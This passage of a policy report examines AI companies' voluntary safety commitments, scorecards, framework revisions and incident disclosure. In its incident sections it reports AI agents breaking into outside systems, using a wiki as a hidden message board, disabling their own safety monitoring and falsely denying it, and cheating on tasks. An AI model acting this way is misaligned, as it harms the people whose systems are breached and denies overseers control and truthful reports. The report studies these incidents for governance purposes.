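Nineteenth-century dentists and doctors asked legislators for authority over their own work, whereas the AI employees asked the government to help create controls that they thought no company could create alone. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the controls voluntarily. In September, the legislators behind the three state laws urged the companies to work together. Their statement, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called coordinated efforts to pace development "likely the only mechanisms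 capable of preventing such a catastrophe". But a coordinated slowdown could also protect the leading companies, much as entry rules protected dentists, so somebody outside the industry would need to check who gained from it.

### Which lessons transfer

The professions' long delays in writing rules are a poor guide to how long AI companies will take. Much of the delay came from volunteer committees, infrequent meetings and state-by-state adoption, none of which apply to a single company. If an AI company takes two years to write a rule, it is probably because the rule would cost money, slow a release or be technically hard to get right.

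Individual discipline probably would not work for AI developers either. It requires a licence that can be withdrawn and a person who can be held responsible, and AI may soon make that person harder to identify. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". A licensed engineer could answer for the AI's work, as California's lawyers must for "technological agents", but only if the engineer can still understand that work. General duties of competence would also be hard to apply. A judge can ask what a careful lawyer would have done, but developers have no settled view of what a careful colleague would do with a model that can detect when it is being tested.

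The lessons about incentives should apply to AI developers, because those lessons do not depend on licensing. Neither a code without penalties nor audits of management systems made chemical companies cleaner, and professional bodies sometimes protected the members who funded them. A scheme that AI companies fund and run could fail in the same ways, so industry codes and the history of auditing are better guides than law or medicine.

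INPO is the most hopeful precedent because it also oversaw a few expert companies that shared a reputation. But those companies hardly competed at first, whereas an AI company that keeps developing its models while its rivals pause could gain a great deal.

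## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI companies made joint promises well before their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the White House eight *voluntary commitments*, public promises with no legal penalty of their own if broken. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. Outsiders have since checked both sets of promises. In 2026 AI agents from several companies broke into other people's computers. These incidents showed how quickly the companies report their own failures.

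### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The only funding they acknowledge is a Stanford fellowship.

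The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13 percent (four indicators). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, whereas every other company had signed at least 15 months before it.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities and limits | 64% |
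| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 23% (17% in the abstract) |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copied them would have the model. The paper gives two averages for this commitment. The average in the abstract is 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero, but it omits three points that Palantir receives in the detailed table. With those points, the average is 23 percent and 10 companies are at zero.

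A zero means that the search found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company that protects its model weights well has a reason not to describe its security. Zeros are harder to excuse on the commitment to reward people for reporting flaws, where eight companies scored nothing, because a secret reward attracts nobody. A zero on public reporting comes close to a broken promise, because the companies had promised to publish. Even OpenAI got no credit for reporting the limitations of its main model.

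High scores can mislead too. Half of the companies made no audio or images, so they automatically passed the indicators on marking such content. The other half averaged 84 percent. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would have done anyway to sell them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so the study cannot show that the commitments changed the companies' behavior.

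The July 2023 version also had a loophole. It covered only models more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company that never built one could argue that it had promised very little.

### Did the industry association help?

The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in July 2023. Members averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

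Company size does not explain the gap. Apple and Nvidia, the world's two most valuable companies at the end of 2024, scored 13 and 50 percent, while the far smaller OpenAI and Anthropic came first and second.

Forum membership may explain a little of the gap. The Forum publishes guidance on putting safety frameworks into practice, and its members almost automatically earned a point for belonging to a group that shares information about risks. But that is only one of 30 indicators, and the gap is equivalent to about ten. Amazon and Meta had also been members for only seven months at the study's evidence cutoff.

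A company's type of business is a more likely cause. All six members build large general-purpose models, and the White House had such companies in mind, since the July text names models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Wang and colleagues note that securing weights makes little sense for signatories that mostly do not develop models. Inflection is weak evidence against this explanation. It built a large model, signed in July 2023, stayed outside the Forum and scored only 37 percent, but Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024. Testing the effect of membership would require scores for Amazon and Meta from before they joined, but the study scored each company only once.

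Members of Responsible Care would probably also have scored well if judged on their published documents, but King and Lenox could check how much their factories polluted. No similar public measure existed for AI companies in 2024.

### The Seoul promise

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they had a deadline. AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that companies agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them.

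Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had a framework. By the deadline, ten of the 16 had published something, several in the last few days, although xAI's was only a draft, which it finished in August. The six that had not published a framework were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and asked whether each company had met every part of the promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, reports the group's finding that six companies complied fully, four complied partly, and six fell short. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) lists Meta and xAI among those that published but did not fully comply. Anthropic received the best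 grade, a B-.

Seven companies therefore wrote their first framework in under nine months, much faster than most states adopted Comment 8. The deadline seems to have worked, since companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

No original signatory that missed the deadline had caught up ten months later. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the commitments, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 frameworks among the 20 signatories in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten came from the companies that had published by the deadline, and two from the newcomers Nvidia and Magic. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives partial credit to IBM for a summary of its existing practices and to Samsung for a framework on AI that runs on its devices. Mistral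 and Z.ai still had published no framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

A published framework did not always contain what the company had promised, either. METR found conditions for halting a model's development in only eight of the 12. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the same 12 against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All scored low, which might be normal for a new field. A bigger problem for anyone checking promises is that the wording was often too vague to show whether a company had kept them. (The next section examines the frameworks and how companies revise them.)

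### The 2026 scorecards

The broadest recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblowing. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, deciding for themselves how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

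| Company | White House score, 2024 | Seoul framework, June 2026 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Published | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 67% | Published | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Signed, none published | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
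| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Signed, none published | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The December figures come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The top three companies' scores barely changed between the editions, and OpenAI's fall from C+ to C reflects a drop of only 0.03 points. Scores near the bottom fell much further, except for Meta's, which rose. The new edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, so some of the falls may reflect changes to the index rather than changes in the companies' behavior.

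xAI shows how little the Seoul deadline demanded. It published a framework and still failed the index, partly because the reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

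No AI company pays for the institute's grades. Most of its money comes from cryptocurrency worth about $665 million that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021. But the institute campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company's people have endorsed its statement calling for that ban. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably object to losing marks for disagreeing with the institute, but these two indicators can't account for a gap of more than two points between Anthropic and Mistral.

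A newer scorecard, launched publicly by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, tests models instead of paperwork and tracks how often AI agents misbehave. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences, with openly downloadable models doing worst. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its task in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. One Google model cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and another in 62.8 percent, so a single grade for the company would hide the difference. Gray Swan is not fully independent of the companies it ranks, since Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

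### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence just before the worst known incidents. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 (see the previous section), and the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI disclosed the breach the next day. Five weeks later, OpenAI published a long technical report, and two independent research firms published their own (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

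OpenAI reported that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and taken full control of at least one. It also conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Few of the professional bodies discussed earlier have published anything so detailed about their own mistakes so soon.

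OpenAI was less open about a second incident. According to Fortune (2026), its agents had also written to several websites, including a German wiki that they used as a message board. OpenAI discussed this publicly only after a press report exposed it. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be covered in research publications. (*Misalignment* means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend.) OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face incident as a security breach, and security breaches have an established routine for telling the people affected. The company added that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing misalignment incidents.

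The distinction is understandable, because laboratories constantly see strange behaviour from models and most of it harms nobody. But OpenAI alone decided which category an incident belonged to, and the website owners had no say.

OpenAI then set up a disclosure framework within weeks. On 16 September it published six cases, along with a new process for staff to report problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June, so the public typically learned of a case three to five months after it happened. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI rated two of the newest cases "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months later.

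Late discovery and late disclosure need different remedies, because a promise to report incidents promptly does not help if the company has not noticed them. Discovery may also get harder. Fortune reports that OpenAI found its Astra model's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

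The delay did not clearly break any promise. The White House commitments included a promise to "work toward information sharing" with governments but set no deadline. The Seoul text mentions sharing sensitive details with trusted parties such as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, which for OpenAI is the United States. California's reporting law might not have applied either, because it generally counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured.

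OpenAI had also told the Future of Life Institute in its survey answers that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Yet Wang and colleagues had given OpenAI full marks for sharing information, partly because it had signed an agreement letting an American government institute test its models. That agreement did not concern warning a foreign health service about a break-in.

The companies may share more with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and flaws, and the Forum announced in February 2026 that they had done so. It did not say which members took part or what kinds of incident they had shared. INPO, the nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body, at least warned the nuclear regulator about serious problems.

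### Anthropic and the others

Anthropic disclosed its first incident on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and had disclosed four by 9 September. In each, a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

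Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly, rather than blaming the setup alone, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Testers working for the British government brought a fifth incident to light.

Meta also disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing, and Google confirmed a similar case in September. After OpenAI disclosed first, its rivals had a reason to search their own records, and admitting an accident probably hurt them less than it would have hurt a company acting alone. This is the most encouraging sign so far that AI companies can influence one another the way nuclear operators did. But four companies had similar accidents in their tests, and the public heard about none of them until one had damaged another company. Fortune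 reports that some safety researchers doubt a voluntary disclosure framework will be enough.

Many of these incidents left traces on other people's computers, so the companies had to expect the news to come out eventually. Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are better evidence of candour, because outsiders would have had little chance of discovering them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

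## How fast do AI companies revise their safety frameworks, and do the revisions strengthen them?

The break-ins of 2026 also tested the companies' safety frameworks, which are meant to settle hard decisions before launch dates or competitors make it harder to be cautious. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have had frameworks the longest.

### From threshold to decision

A typical framework starts with a *capability threshold*, a description of something dangerous a model might be able to do. The company tests whether a model can do it. If it can, the framework calls for particular safeguards, and the company decides whether to continue training the model or release it. OpenAI took all these steps in August 2026 with a model called Astra.

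OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August, after several days of tests, that the company "cannot rule out" that the model Astra had reached this threshold.

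The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI held back its largest training run and paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the company's first Critical rating and described the stronger safeguards it would use. OpenAI later released the model.

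Other thresholds are harder to test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of its framework, sets one for AI that automates AI research. One way to reach it is for AI to make one year's progress equal that of two normal years. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so reaching the threshold this way would take roughly that much progress in one year. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than extra staff or computers, caused much of the increase, and no single test of a model can establish that.

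### Fourteen versions in under three years

The three companies published at least 14 versions of their safety frameworks between September 2023 and July 2026. In the table, a stricter change requires a company to do more or to act at a lower level of danger, and a looser change lets it do less or wait for a higher level of danger.

| Date | Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First version | |
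| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Adds a threshold for AI research; allows six months between tests instead of three | Mixed |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests early | Mixed |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | No longer requires protection against sophisticated insiders at the level then coming into use | Looser |
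| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the general promise not to train or release without adequate safeguards; adds risk reports and public goals | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Defines the AI research threshold more clearly; confirms that Anthropic may pause anyway | Clarifying |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Lets an independent trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
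| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Narrows the AI research threshold; shows full risk reports to fewer staff; requires disclosure of redactions | Mixed |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | | |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Drops persuasion as a tracked risk; covers misaligned models used inside the company; allows for rivals' conduct | Mixed |
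| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1 | First version | |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2 | Recommends security levels and plans for deceptive models; allows for rivals' conduct | Mixed |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3 | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Stricter |

Anthropic published the nine versions of its safety framework an average of 4.2 months apart, and five of the eight gaps were shorter than seven weeks. But most of the short gaps separate small revisions. The complete rewrites took longer: version 2.0 came 13 months after the first version, and version 3.0 came 16 months after version 2.0. OpenAI took 16 months to publish its second version, and Google DeepMind published its first three versions about eight months apart.

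These are still short gaps by professional standards. The State Bar of California kept its first AI guidance for 30 months, and the federation of American medical boards kept a telemedicine policy for eight years. Much of a framework's text can also be older than its latest version. On 18 August 2026, 16 months after version 2, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. According to Constantin, most of the text dated from December 2023, so it was 32 months old.

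### Moving the thresholds

Only two of the 11 revisions, Anthropic's version 3.2 and Google DeepMind's third version, were clearly stricter overall. Mixed revisions are hard to judge overall because a company can drop one danger from its list and add another in the same revision.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version covers the danger of misaligned models used inside the company, which the old version barely mentioned. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes that change and finds the new structure more sensible, but objects that the text does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

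OpenAI removed persuasion at the same time. Its first framework had rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against that person's interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet the revised framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing but accepted that much of the response has to come from society as a whole. When asked to assess the decision, OpenAI's o3 model recommended restoring persuasion, at least as a subject of research. Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to the same danger five months later, when it added its manipulation threshold.

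Anthropic introduced or changed its threshold for dangerous AI research capabilities in five of the eight revisions to its safety framework. Version 2.0 introduced the threshold, and version 2.1 split it into a lower level (automating the work of a junior researcher) and a higher one (speeding up AI progress dramatically). Version 3.0 reworded it, version 3.1 clarified the new wording, and version 3.4 narrowed it. Under the July text, AI could contribute enormously to research without crossing the threshold if other things slowed and overall progress stayed steady as a result.

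Anthropic says it narrowed the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. That is reasonable, but a company that depends heavily on AI to maintain its usual pace could already have lost much of its understanding of how its models are made without crossing the narrower threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Promises to pause

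The most important revision was Anthropic's in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the demanding safeguards into the industry recommendations. The current text still states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

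Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones stop, it says, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral promises did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

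The argument could be right about any particular pause, since a six-month stop by one company might only send its customers to a worse one. It is less convincing as a reason to give up the promise. A rule against dangerous training matters mainly when following it puts the company at a disadvantage, and competition was certain to be one source of that disadvantage. Anthropic also admits that the situation it feared, in which it paused while reckless rivals continued, "has not yet arisen".

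On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its updates page that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds. Crossing it would have required a detailed written case about the dangers of misaligned models. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy. The timing was awkward, but it does not prove that this difficulty led to the replacement. A rewrite of that size must have been under way for some time, and Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

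On 10 November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, it amended its prospectus, the legal document for investors, to report that it had met the redefined higher threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed. Anthropic based its finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the amendment, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both findings can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed progress.

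In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, an outside organisation, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR already thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the line by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The public still cannot check the November finding because some of the forecasts remain secret.

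Anthropic could continue after meeting the threshold, but the policy then calls for ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, more testing of the company's safeguards and alignment, and risk reports with outside review. Much stronger protection of model weights is only an industry-wide recommendation. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have needed adequate safeguards before training a model that crossed the higher research threshold. The definitions have since changed, so it is unclear whether the older policy would have stopped Anthropic.

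Twenty days later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive rather than a response to an incident. The company's shares rose about 7 percent that morning, so investors did not react badly to the decision in this case.

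Critics wanted more. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had already declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposes a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

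In August the roles had been reversed, with OpenAI slowing work on Astra while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September both had paused some training or releases, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI had a written duty to halt, which may have contributed to its slowdown. Anthropic's written duties had become narrower, and its later delay depended on its managers' judgement.

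### If a rival does less

Kaplan's worry about competitors now appears in all three frameworks. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that a clause added in April 2025 lets OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version made its use of the recommended protections depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

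Anthropic had an escape clause earlier than its critics sometimes suggest. A footnote in the October 2024 version of its safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 built the policy around this exception, and an appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in different competitive situations.

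If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model past the AI research threshold, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match those safeguards and delay development until it can. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but will not necessarily delay.

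The appendix contains no promise for a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, and Anthropic says only that it will "strongly consider" pausing in that case. The scores in the previous section suggest that the industry is in such a race in 2026. Anthropic also admits that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell which situation it is in.

Clauses like OpenAI's could let standards fall in stages. If one company relaxes a safeguard, a second may relax its own in response, and a third could then cite both. Each could truthfully argue that its own decision added little to the total risk. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could raise standards, but only if all the relevant competitors are careful first. American nuclear operators avoided this problem partly because they hardly competed with one another.

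### Measured against the models

Hacking is one of the few AI abilities that outsiders have measured over time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended one. On 1 December the institute reported that two versions of Astra had beaten its hardest network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never beaten that network.

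The two results were about eight months apart. The American Bar Association took 20 months to issue its first opinion on generative AI, long enough for two and a half such jumps. OpenAI went 16 months between versions of its safety framework, long enough for two. Anthropic published four versions of its framework between the beginning of April and early July, so by a simple count it revised the framework much faster than the models improved.

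But Anthropic's change log for those four versions does not mention hacking, and version 3.4 has no threshold for it. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research. Anthropic has other safeguards against hackers, but its most frequently revised policy does not specify when a model is too good at hacking to release. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, included a Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI had not revised its framework for 16 months when Astra approached that level, but the framework still led the company to slow down.

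The eight-month figure is rough. The institute ran the December tests with the models' safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The networks differed in ways other than difficulty, and the dates depend partly on when the institute had each model and network ready. Hacking may also have improved faster than other skills, so a measure of progress in biology or legal research could give a quite different interval.

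To see when a rule became wrong, it helps to compare a particular change in capability with the rule it affects, as with the hypothetical surveyors whose software began writing to clients. A capability score cannot show this by itself. If a model becomes better at hacking, a promise about test environments could suddenly become wrong if it assumed that models could not escape from them, but the Bar Association's advice on billing would be no worse.

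OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in allows such a comparison. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and announced four weeks later that it would rewrite its framework. It had already changed its practice on 7 August, when it began using a new monitoring system whenever Astra used tools. The system reads the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) and is supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It adds about 20 percent to the computing required, and OpenAI has made it compulsory for an important kind of training on its most capable models.

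Few professional bodies could match that. Still, the monitoring came after the attack. OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do, so it had not been monitoring it. Its old framework would probably have been adequate if it had been applied to that model early enough. Drafting frameworks faster does not help much when a company misjudges its own model.

### The company holds the pen

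An AI company can remove an inconvenient duty from its safety framework just before the duty applies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect but need not give earlier notice.

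In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days later than its policy allowed, and then doubled the permitted interval between tests to six months. It says the three-month schedule had produced rushed, lower-quality tests. That may well be true, and the three-day delay did little harm, but Anthropic could extend its own deadline after missing it, which a lawyer could not do.

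On 14 May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its next security level, ASL-3, to withstand threats from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Anthropic argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model, and that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft. This argument would have been easier to believe if Anthropic had made it a year earlier, with no model waiting for release.

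Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing dated versions of its framework and explaining most changes, sometimes with every altered word marked. Few professional bodies do as much. It also protects staff who report breaches and pays an outside reviewer to check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. The review does not assess whether the resulting decisions were safe, and the chemical industry's audits have the same limit.

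Version 3.0 also replaced some fixed duties with dated public goals on which Anthropic grades itself. The company has met at least some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it aimed to build by January 2027 an internal method that found weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It reported success in October. The policy calls such goals "not hard commitments", so Anthropic must admit missing one but does not have to stop anything.

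A framework also depends on the people who apply it. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, but OpenAI insisted that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders could not easily tell who was right. The written framework had not changed, so its version history would not show whether the team still existed.

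Fast revision therefore solves only part of the pacing problem. These companies can rewrite a rule within weeks of learning that it is wrong, which professional bodies seldom do, but they can do the same when a rule becomes expensive. Readers of the new version often cannot tell which happened, because companies give a technical explanation in both cases and the evidence that would show the real reason is usually confidential.

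A company that discovers a new danger should be able to tighten its policy the same day, so a waiting period would work better if it applied only to changes that loosen a policy. Those changes could take effect after several months and exclude any model already in training. Anthropic could also let its trust veto a looser version, since the board currently only has to consult the trust. Somebody would still have to decide which changes count as looser, which is not obvious for about half of the revisions so far.

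## Would an industry standards authority for frontier AI work better?

A company that writes its own safety framework can loosen it when a launch is near. If several companies gave a shared body control over their safety rules, none could loosen them alone. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning such a body. Its success would depend mostly on what it could do to a company that ignored its rules.

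### The Hassabis proposal

The plan grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay published on 14 July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis asks the United States to create a standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbroking regulator. The federal government would oversee the body, and industry would provide most of its funding.

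1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". Weaker models are exempt.
2. The developer of a frontier model shares it with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test the model for dangerous skills, such as hacking, and for signs of deception.
4. After release, the developer and the body deal with any critical weaknesses that turn up.

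Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model from any country would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger seemed serious enough.

Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter, more often than any professional body discussed earlier revised its guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's two hacking results were about eight months apart, so the authority could have updated its tests two or three times in between. It would write the first tests in consultation with the companies. Later it would develop secret ones, because a company that knows the questions can train a model to answer them.

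The 30 days are a maximum, however, so a company that handed over its model the day before launch would still comply. A review just before release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face hack. Hassabis would encourage companies to keep strong internal security, but only as good practice.

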